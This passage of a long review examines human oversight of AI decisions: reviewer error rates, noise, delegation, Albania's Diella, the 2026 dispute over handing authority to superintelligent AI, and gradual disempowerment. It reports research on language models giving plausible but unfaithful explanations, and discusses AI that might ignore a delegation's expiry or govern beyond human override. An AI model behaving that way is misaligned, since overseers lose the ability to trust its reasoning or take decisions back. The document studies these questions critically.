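Ji's argument about illusory choices concerns the people whose lives the decision changes, whereas the critics so far have focused on the reviewer. An applicant may be able to find out how to raise her score but not to question what it measures. Ji thinks the danger is greatest for people with few trusted advisers and little room for error.

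Ji's cases involve people who used AI willingly. In one, a security guard in Guangdong prepared for a meeting about a publishing contract that a chatbot had invented. The argument seems stronger for someone who never chose the system, such as a benefit claimant who cannot take her claim to another welfare office. A more attentive caseworker would help her if her score were wrong, but would not give her a say in whether the office used scores. Ji wants institutions to record the assumptions behind a recommendation, offer second chances, and let people return to options that the recommendation closed off.

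### Approval before adoption

Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm in the decision at all, and give empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only after approval.

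Green's proposal reverses the burden of proof. Many present policies let an agency name a reviewer and leave critics to show that she is ineffective. Under the proposal, a city that promised an official would catch wrong traffic counts would have to test whether officials catch them. That test would not cover w, but residents could discuss w at the democratic stage, before the software ranked any roads. This makes the proposal better suited to value-laden decisions than a reviewer at the end.

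### Is weak oversight better than none?

Defenders of oversight can point out that reviewers catch some errors. Green himself notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many mistaken risk scores, and he accepts that oversight may improve. If a reviewer prevents even a few wrong refusals, removing her seems perverse.

Whether that answers Green depends on what would have happened without the oversight rule. Suppose caseworkers alone wrongly refuse 50 of every 1,000 benefit claims, an AI system alone wrongly refuses 80, and the system with reviewers wrongly refuses 60. The reviewers prevent 20 errors. But if the agency bought the system only because the rule made it look safe, the rule has added 10 errors. If p is the probability that the agency would have bought the system anyway, the expected number of errors without the rule is 80p + 50(1 − p), or 50 + 30p.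 With the rule it is 60, so the rule helps only if p is above one third.

If better reviewers reduced the total to 45, the rule would help at any value of p. Green's claim that policies legitimise bad systems therefore matters most if his claim about reviewers' abilities is also true.

Another reply is that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and of interfaces second. Even *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends better design, including regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and reviewers who gain nothing from approving an output. It also suggests tracking whether reviewers spend less time per case while approving just as much, but warns that managers could misuse this monitoring. These measures cost money and slow the work down, and many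 organisations bought AI to save money and time. If good oversight is possible but few organisations will pay for it, the critics are largely right that the policies give false assurance, even though they are wrong that people can't oversee AI well.

Institutional review could fail in the same ways individual review does. The World Economic Forum article observes that elected bodies have trouble translating technical facts into terms they can debate, and that the EU's AI Office must draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates. Spatola warns that disclosures and impact assessments can be as much a formality as a reviewer's signature. Ji notes that public participation may merely legitimise a system if it does not shift authority. A council that has to approve 60 systems a year, many of which change with every software update, may start approving them by habit.

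Still, a public hearing has some advantages over a reviewer at a screen. It takes place before the agency has spent the money, it does not require hours of unbroken attention, and opponents of the system can attend and look for faults.

### What would prove the critics wrong

Most of the critics' claims are at least partly empirical.

| Claim | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|
| People cannot oversee algorithms as policies require (Green) | Under normal workloads, ordinary reviewers reliably reverse wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone |
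| Oversight policies help flawed systems gain acceptance (Green) | Agencies with an oversight duty adopt no more flawed systems than similar agencies without one |
| The nearest operator tends to absorb the blame in publicised failures (Elish) | Across a large sample of such failures, blame matches the control that each party had |
| Monitoring wears away the skills it needs (Bainbridge; *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*) | After years of monitoring, people do the task unaided as well as colleagues who never stopped doing it |
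| "Human in the loop" often describes a person with no evident effect (Wilson and colleagues) | Audits of systems sold with this label find that the person usually improves decisions |
| People affected by AI often have only the appearance of a choice (Ji) | Most of them know about the system and can refuse it or contest its aims at little cost |

Researchers have tested the claim about reviewers' abilities far more than the claim about acceptance. Green infers the second claim mainly from how policies work and how officials justify their systems. Testing it by comparing agencies would be difficult because those with oversight duties probably differ from the others in other ways too.

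Data alone cannot settle whether the Uber driver deserved her conviction or whether residents are owed a vote on w. Data can help test the claim about reviewers' abilities, but the test has to be different when the decision is value-laden. Researchers could tell officials that their council puts access first, show them a ranking made with w at 0.8, and count how many object.

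## The case for giving AI more of the decision

Critics of required human oversight mostly take the evidence of weak review as a reason for agencies to adopt fewer AI systems. The same evidence could also support letting AI decide more. If a hurried official adds little to a ranking, a city might do better to stop requiring her approval and spend the time improving the ranking formula.

### Three kinds of delegation

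"Letting AI decide" can mean three different things, and the arguments for one often do not support the others.

| Proposal | What the AI system does with the road budget | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI carries out a task | Applies the council's w and issues the repair orders | The goal, the weight and whether to keep the system |
| AI recommends the trade-off | Proposes a value of w, with reasons | Whether to adopt it |
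| AI governs | Sets w and changes it on its own authority | Nothing that the system could not overrule |

Even an AI system that only carries out a task can have harsh effects. The US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, pays vendors to use AI to quickly reject requests for "wasteful" treatment. According to *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, critics have called this programme a bounty on denying care. The essay describes the AI's role as "ministerial", meaning that it applies a policy officials have chosen, and notes that AI could equally automate a different policy. A patient who objects to the programme is therefore objecting to the incentive, which people set.

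### Noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein gave the best-known account of inconsistent human judgement in *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same, as distinct from bias, which pushes judgements in one direction. In one study they describe, 208 US federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases and unanimously agreed to impose a prison term in only three. At an insurance company, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

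We can measure noise even when nobody knows the right answer, just as we can see how widely shots are scattered from the back of a target, without seeing the bullseye. Measuring noise is therefore useful for value-laden decisions, where error rates often mean little.

When there is a standard to compare judgements with, the mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Suppose the council has set w at 0.5, but five officials apply its policy by feel, in effect using 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Their average is correct, so they have no bias, but their noise is about 0.14, which gives a mean squared error of 0.02. The policy favours Road B, but the two officials with the highest weights would repair Road A, so whether the families behind Road B get their road repaired depends on which official is on duty.

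Suppose the software always uses 0.6 by mistake. It has no noise and a bias of 0.1, so its average error is 0.01, half that of the officials, but it picks Road A every time. The software would depart from the council's policy in about 17% of choices, and the officials in 20%, over many pairs of roads whose rankings flip at weights spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. The software's consistency would mean fewer mistakes, but they would all favour traffic, so the same sort of district would lose out every year.

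Some human biases affect values directly. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Hardly anyone would defend those figures as a considered view of what the birds are worth. A formula that assigns a value to each bird would at least give a higher total for 200,000 birds than for 2,000.

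The noise argument is much weaker before the council has agreed on a policy. Two councillors who prefer different weights may be representing different residents, so their judgements need not match. A rule can also reduce noise without AI. US sentencing guidelines made sentences more uniform from the late 1980s, and differences between judges grew again after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Many judges had disliked the guidelines because they left too little room for the individual case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein mostly recommend better procedures for human judgement, such as collecting separate opinions before a discussion, and do not propose handing such decisions over entirely.

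### Weights that someone can inspect

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. If a manager rejects a woman's job application, a court cannot rerun his decision with a man's name on the form, and he may not know his own reasons. Whoever builds a hiring algorithm has to choose what it should predict, which information it may use and which past cases it will learn from. An investigator with access to those choices can question each one and submit altered applications to see what changes. An employer with the same access can see how much of one goal it gives up for another.

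This is the best reply to the worry about "values laundering". The road software hid the city's priorities from the official, but it also recorded them where an auditor could find them. An official who favours commuters by instinct leaves much less evidence. If the council wants to change its priorities, it can change a weight from 0.6 to 0.5 and see the effect in every ranking the next morning. Changing how forty officials weigh traffic against access would take months of training, and the council would struggle to tell whether it had worked.

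Kleinberg and his co-authors say their claim holds only if rules require organisations to keep the necessary records and let investigators see them. A weight that a vendor keeps secret is no easier to contest than a manager's instinct. The formula also doesn't make it easier to decide what w should be, so this argument supports letting AI carry out a trade-off much more strongly than it supports letting AI choose one.

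### Speed, scale and the wish to delegate

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 cases a day and employs ten reviewers who each work eight hours without a break. They have less than 29 seconds for each case. Giving every case five minutes would take more than 100 reviewers. In card fraud or cyberattacks, even 29 seconds may be too long, because by then the money may be gone or the intruder may have moved on. The human check can become the weakest part of the process, adding delay while catching little. Supporters of delegation would have people set the rule carefully, let the system apply it, and examine a sample of its decisions afterwards.

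Speed is a good reason to automate fraud checks but a poor reason to automate budgets, because a council has months to decide how much weight to give each priority and gains little by getting an answer in a second.

People may also want to delegate. A patient who tells her surgeon to do whatever seems best has not obviously lost her autonomy, because she chose to trust the surgeon. If an AI system had a better record than the surgeon, a rule that stopped her from trusting it would override her wishes for her own good. The same objection could be made to UNESCO's paragraph on medicine, under which people should always make the final decision on treatment.

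Respect for autonomy does not justify every delegation, though. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because the seller gives up all later choices. By the same reasoning, respect for autonomy justifies letting a patient trust an AI system only while she can change her mind. It also does not rebut the argument from legitimacy, since residents who voted against letting an AI system set w have not chosen to trust it.

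### What AI decides in Albania and the Emirates

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. But the president's decree made Rama himself legally responsible for creating and operating Diella.

The government has since described a more limited role for Diella. According to a statement in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support every step of procurement, but people will still make the decisions. Rama said Diella would compile a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect documents. He also said Diella would supervise technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids. The government was only about to start building this procurement system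 when he described it.

It is unclear when the system will start. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* gives the economy minister's target as autumn of the following year, but the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* puts the start of AI use "within the autumn". By the government's own account, Diella is a minister in title but cannot award contracts. The planned supervision of bids could still matter a great deal, because an official who receives one recommended bidder may rarely choose another.

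The people who build such a system also need oversight. 24 ore's *OCCRP* (2026) summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. The article reports that the state agency that created Diella is at the centre of a criminal investigation into rigged tenders and bribery. These are suspicions, and they do not show that anyone tampered with Diella. Even so, explicit weights protect the public only if someone independent of that agency can read them.

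The United Arab Emirates has given AI a role in law-making. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to use AI to track the effects of laws and suggest amendments. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National AI System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. Ministers make the decisions in both cases, but AI could influence which laws they consider changing. Emiratis do not elect their rulers, so they could not vote out a minister who followed bad advice from AI or from a person.

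### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about the most far-reaching proposal, AI that governs. The argument began with an Axios article about Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who described a common view inside the company that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to these sources, some employees expect people to hand authority to such systems safely, and often think it right to do so. Mills did not say how many employees held this view.

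Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about quite different kinds of delegation. In February he said that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Both remarks are about tasks, though very grave ones. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving orders to people. In an essay that year he raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people, perhaps on a basis derived from human values, which would be close to governing. He has also said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had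 often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rival executives had already criticised the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference the same month.

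Amodei replied on the day the Axios article appeared. According to Castro, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He argued that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He said the reporting blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought it was clearly desirable in many cases for AI to complete whole tasks, but said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

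Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) reports that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with that criticism, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

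Commentators disagree about how to read Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the Axios framing uncharitable and finds Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The unnamed sources and public remarks can't establish what most of Anthropic's staff believe.

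People can also expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation a "silent consensus" in the industry. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. He makes the case himself in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture.

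Some people defend letting AI govern. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who writes that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it reliably had good aims, he would rather let it choose the direction for itself and humanity. Mills also reports a similar argument about self-driving cars. On this argument, people should drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, and refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters better than anyone.

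The comparison with cars fails for decisions that depend on values. A crash record can show that the software drives well because nearly everyone agrees that fewer road deaths are better, but no such record could show that an AI system had struck the right balance between commuters and a district without cars. Alexander's condition is meant to address this, but Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent, and asks where most of humanity would have given its consent.

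Judging by their statements, Amodei, Wang and Altman all reject AI that governs, and their companies all build AI that carries out tasks. In their exchange, they say little about AI that recommends which trade-off to make, which is the most likely arrangement for a council's budget.

### Chatbots do not have a w

The argument from explicit weights was made for formulas and models that predict a defined outcome. It does not transfer easily to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, because they store no such weights. If a councillor asks a chatbot which weight it used, the chatbot can give a figure, but that figure may not have affected its recommendation.

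In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. Those models are old, but the experiment shows why a plausible explanation is weak evidence of how a system reached its answer.

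Defenders can reply that people also invent reasons, and that an auditor can at least question a chatbot a thousand times and estimate the weight its answers imply. But the estimate might change when somebody rephrases the question or the vendor updates the model. It would be safer for the chatbot to suggest values for the weight, w, and argue for them, while the council chooses one and an ordinary formula applies it. The city would then have the chatbot's advice, and residents could still contest the number.

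### Taking the decision back

A council can repeal a formula in an evening, but it may find it much harder to resume work that it has delegated for ten years. By then the officials who knew how to rank roads may have left, and the budget may no longer cover their salaries. A company that takes decisions back from AI may also lose business to competitors that do not.

The danger is greater for governments, because the power they automate can be used against the people who might want it back. *liberty by design up to speed version*, a text on AI and democracy, warns that automating the military and the executive without stronger checks could give leaders so much power that "we may never be free again". Today a would-be tyrant needs thousands of officials and soldiers to obey, and some may refuse.

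Councils can make some delegations easier to reverse, for example by letting each one expire after two years unless they vote to renew it, and by having staff rank a few roads by hand every year. These precautions would work for software that applies a weight, but not for an AI system that really governed, because that system could decide whether to honour the expiry date.

Mowshowitz thinks the only stable alternative anyone has to handover to superintelligent AI is not building it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for a partial restriction, with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would at least address the right problem, since people cannot take back a decision from a system they cannot overrule.

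### Losing influence without a handover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if nobody decided to let AI govern. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. A government that depends on its citizens' labour has a practical reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.

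As AI replaces citizens' labour, states have less practical reason to heed them. A state that raises most of its revenue from AI companies could ignore its citizens more safely, much as some oil-rich states have done. Losses of human influence in one area would then speed up losses in others. Companies that no longer need many workers could spend their profits on lobbying for rules that suit them, while AI-written media shaped what voters wanted. Each step might look sensible to the people who took it, and all this could happen without any AI system seeking power.

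This is a serious problem for Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks. A society could delegate one task after another and keep every election, yet leave voters with little influence over what happens. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a similar outcome, in which nobody understands the world's financial and political systems.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from mechanisms whose strength is hard to judge. Retired people do little paid work in most rich democracies, yet politicians court them because they vote, so influence does not depend on labour alone. But their governments still need millions of other people to work. People might also use AI to follow politics and defend their interests, which would slow or even reverse their disempowerment.

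The argument does show a limit of judging delegations one at a time. A city might be right to automate its road repairs, benefit checks and procurement, because each system does the job well and the council can switch it off. But reviewing each system separately would not show whether the council could switch off all three in the same year and still run the city.

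## Whether reviewers catch AI errors, and what helps them

Officials check an AI system's decisions partly to reduce errors, but they can also add errors. Suppose a system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 of them wrong. Reviewers fix 40% of these errors, which leaves 30. They also wrongly override 3% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 28.5 errors on average. The average total is then 58.5 errors, compared with 50 without review.

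These reviewers wrongly override only 3% of the correct decisions. But there are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so even this low rate adds almost three errors per 100 decisions, compared with the five that were there to begin with.

More generally, let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers fix, and f the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override:

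Error rate without review = e

Error rate with review = e(1 − c) + f(1 − e)

Review reduces errors when ec > f(1 − e), or equivalently when c/f > (1 − e)/e.

| AI error rate (e) | c must be more than | If c is 40%, f must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 times f | 10% |
| 10% | 9 times f | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 times f | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 times f | 0.4% |

Reviewers have to be more selective about overriding an AI system as it gets more accurate. If the system's error rate falls to 1% and the reviewers don't change their habits, they will fix 4 errors in 1,000 cases and introduce almost 30 new ones.

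The condition is simpler for yes-or-no decisions, where review reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are correct. In the example, only 41% are correct (20 of 48.5). An agency can therefore check whether its reviewers help by re-examining a sample of their overrides. To learn how many errors they miss, it must also examine decisions they accepted.

So far, every error has counted as equally bad. An agency might think it worse to refuse a family money they need than to pay a claim it should have refused. If each of the 20 errors that the reviewers fixed would have done at least one and a half times as much harm as each of the 28.5 they added, the review was worthwhile. Someone has to make a value judgement to set that ratio.

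Rules such as Article 14 of the AI Act require that a reviewer be able to override an output. To estimate c and f, researchers need cases where they know the right answer.

### A wrong mark with an AI label

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was harsh. Others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was lenient. The researchers told a random half that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

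When the 5 was harsh, the teachers' marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI system had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased this gap by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was lenient, the gap was about 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the AI label, which is not a clear difference. That estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But a combined analysis found that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

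The label affected the teachers less than the mark itself did. If every teacher had left the 5 unchanged, the gap would have been 3 points. On average, the teachers closed only a little over half of that gap, even when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, and even with the answers already checked for them. People tend to defer to whatever answer they are shown, and an AI label seems to make this somewhat worse.

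Teachers' opinions of the grader's competence accounted statistically for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. This is only suggestive, because the teachers gave those opinions after they had given their marks. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

Harsh marks may be a common AI error. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven AI graders with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects. All seven gave lower marks on average, by 6 to 48 points out of 100. The assistants may have been generous, but if AI graders do tend to be harsh, teachers are most likely to defer to them on the errors they make most often.

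The Greek experiment was easier than real marking in some ways, because the teachers had a list of correct answers and only one piece of work to mark. But no student's grade depended on the result, so the teachers had less reason to be careful.

Expertise may not be much protection either. An article in Digital Health Insights describes experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and her colleagues, in which doctors judged a treatment for patients whom an AI system had classified by their sensitivity to it. In one experiment, patients healed at the same rate with or without the treatment. The doctors failed to notice this, and did about as badly as lay people had in an earlier study.

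### Hiring and lending

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct an AI system that discriminates. In Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock and played a game that involved repaying a loan. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

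One group of professionals decided without AI. Another saw grades from a "generic" AI system that took gender and nationality into account, favouring men strongly and Germans less strongly. A third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which kind of system they had.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and the generic system, and didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, which is roughly the opposite of automation bias.

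Yet this weak influence changed whom the professionals picked. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair system they no longer did so, and with the generic system they favoured men. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality, partly because the professionals overrode it in favour of the kinds of applicant they preferred.

The professionals in the experiment did not rely on the AI much, and they did not become more selective when they knew it was biased. The Commission's own summaries can seem to conflict because they emphasise different findings, but both are accurate. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one.

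*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, found much stronger deference. It analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two belonged to one other racial group, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

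For well-paid jobs, participants without AI chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI system recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI had milder biases modelled on real systems, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. Some participants thought the recommendations were poor but were still influenced by them.

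The two experiments differ in ways that might explain the contrast. The European professionals had money at stake, and their applicants differed in education, income and interview scores. The Washington participants were choosing among people who were about equally good, so following the AI was an easy way to break a tie. If that is the reason, AI advice has most influence when the evidence doesn't settle a choice, as in value-laden decisions. The Greek experiment provides a hint of this too, since the AI label had its largest effect on humanities teachers, whose marking usually relies more on judgement. Neither comparison is a proper test, because the groups also differed in other ways.

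There is also evidence that people can be fairer than AI. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform who searched a CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. More deliberation by recruiters was associated with fairer results. However, searching for candidates is a different task from reviewing a list that AI has already made.

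### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. The review covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract on The Living Library, a research digest. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

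Combining people with AI improved performance when people outperformed the AI, and reduced it when the AI outperformed people. Thomas Malone told MIT Sloan that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. MIT Sloan reported that human-AI combinations often fell short on decisions but showed more promise on creative tasks.

People working with AI can do better than people alone and still do worse than AI alone. A hospital whose doctors work without AI should ask whether they would do better with it. An agency that already has an automated system and is considering adding reviewers should ask whether the combination would do better than the system alone. The second test is harder to pass, and Gaube and colleagues treat outperforming both people and AI as the most demanding form of effective oversight. AI has improved a great deal since June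 2023, so there are probably now more tasks in which it outperforms people and a reviewer is likely to make the results worse.

Adding a person can also fail because the person trusts AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which is a mistake if both rely on the same scan. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give cases to either a person or AI alone, and only rarely to a person assisted by AI.

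Sorting cases this way could spare reviewers a lot of routine checking. But it requires someone to know in advance which cases the AI handles badly, and it leaves nobody checking the cases that go to the AI.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) is a newer analysis of the 74 studies in the Vaccaro review. It suggests that the experiments understated how well people can perform. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the studies gave such feedback, so most participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

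Berger and colleagues measured how much humans and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone. The combination did an estimated 0.12 standard deviations better in experiments with feedback and 0.17 worse in experiments without it. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. None of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about the studies with feedback may explain the difference between the estimates.

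### Reviewers who did better

Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many mistaken risk scores. These staff answer a hotline and decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that a tool condenses hundreds of facts from county records into one risk score, and that guidelines strongly encourage staff to investigate the highest-scoring cases. At one point the tool was miscalculating some of its inputs, so researchers could see how staff responded to wrong scores in real work.

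According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the staff drew on their experience and outside information to send some low-scoring cases for investigation. They could also work around the tool's mistake by looking up the correct family history in the county's data systems.

These staff had advantages over a typical reviewer because they heard from the caller directly, could consult the original records and had the authority to depart from the score. An official who sees only a ranking and a summary that the same system wrote has no comparable way to discover a mistake. But good information is not always enough. It wasn't for the Greek teachers, who had everything they needed to work out the right mark.

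Teaching assistants at the University of Michigan also made many changes to an AI system's work. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a trial with 11 assistants and 354 economics students. For each item in the marking rubric, the AI judged whether an essay met it and suggested feedback. The assistants could reverse any judgement with a click, and they chose what feedback the student saw. Each assistant worked on one assignment with the AI and another without it.

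The assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* describes this as agreeing with 88% and correcting the remaining 12%. That description is accurate only if the assistants were right whenever they disagreed with the AI. An expert who checked a sample of 60 essays found the AI wrong in 15.4% of its judgements. If that rate held throughout the trial, the assistants missed more than a quarter of the AI's errors even if every change they made was right, and more if some changes were wrong. The 12% is therefore a rate of disagreement, not a value for c.

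Students whose assistants wrote feedback with AI made better revisions than students whose assistants worked alone. Michigan Engineering compares the difference to moving from the 50th to the 70th percentile. This is good evidence that AI helped the assistants, but not that the assistants improved on the AI, because no group of students received the AI's feedback unreviewed. The researchers also used AI to score the essays, in much the same way as it had judged the rubric items.

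When an AI and a human reviewer disagree, either may be wrong. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes a check on the marking of handwritten university exams, in which reviewers examined cases where an AI system and a human marker differed by at least half a mark. They made 19 adjustments, of which eight favoured the AI and seven overrode it. Some of the overrides concerned written answers where the AI had matched keywords. Counting every disagreement as an AI error would have greatly exaggerated how often the AI was wrong.

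### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People might defer less to an AI's answer if they had to give their own first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. They also tested two related designs, one that made people wait for the AI's answer and one that showed it only on request. Taken together, the three designs made people less likely to accept wrong advice than simply showing them the AI's answer with an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced this error.

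People have to commit to an answer about the actual case, not just say what they value in general. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals stated which characteristics they valued before they saw any applicants, and the generic AI system still changed their choices.

The main drawback of having reviewers judge cases before they see the AI's answer is the extra time. Suppose a reviewer takes one minute to check an AI's answer and five minutes to judge a case from scratch. Doing both for 1,000 cases takes 100 hours, compared with about 17 for checking alone, so the agency loses most of the time that AI was supposed to save. Having her judge first in a random tenth of the cases would add only about eight hours. This would not directly protect the other cases, but it would show the agency how often its reviewers change their minds after seeing the AI's answer.

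### Explanations

Explanations are a popular way to help reviewers catch AI errors, but they often fail on their own. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) summarises several tests. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues found the same with language models in 2025, but participants became more discerning when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency in the explanation. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that showing people similar examples improved their decisions, while showing how much each factor had contributed did not.

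The Joint Research Centre's professionals saw the second kind of explanation, a grade for each characteristic, including gender. They could see that the generic system was marking women down, but they followed it as often as the fair one. Participants said afterwards that they saw their role as representing their employer, and asked for more guidance on when to override the AI, which the explanations did not provide.

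Feedback may make explanations more useful. In Berger and colleagues' analysis, when people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, but that estimate is based on only 24 results and the true effect could be zero. This may be because people need to see what an explanation looks like when the AI is wrong before they can learn from it.

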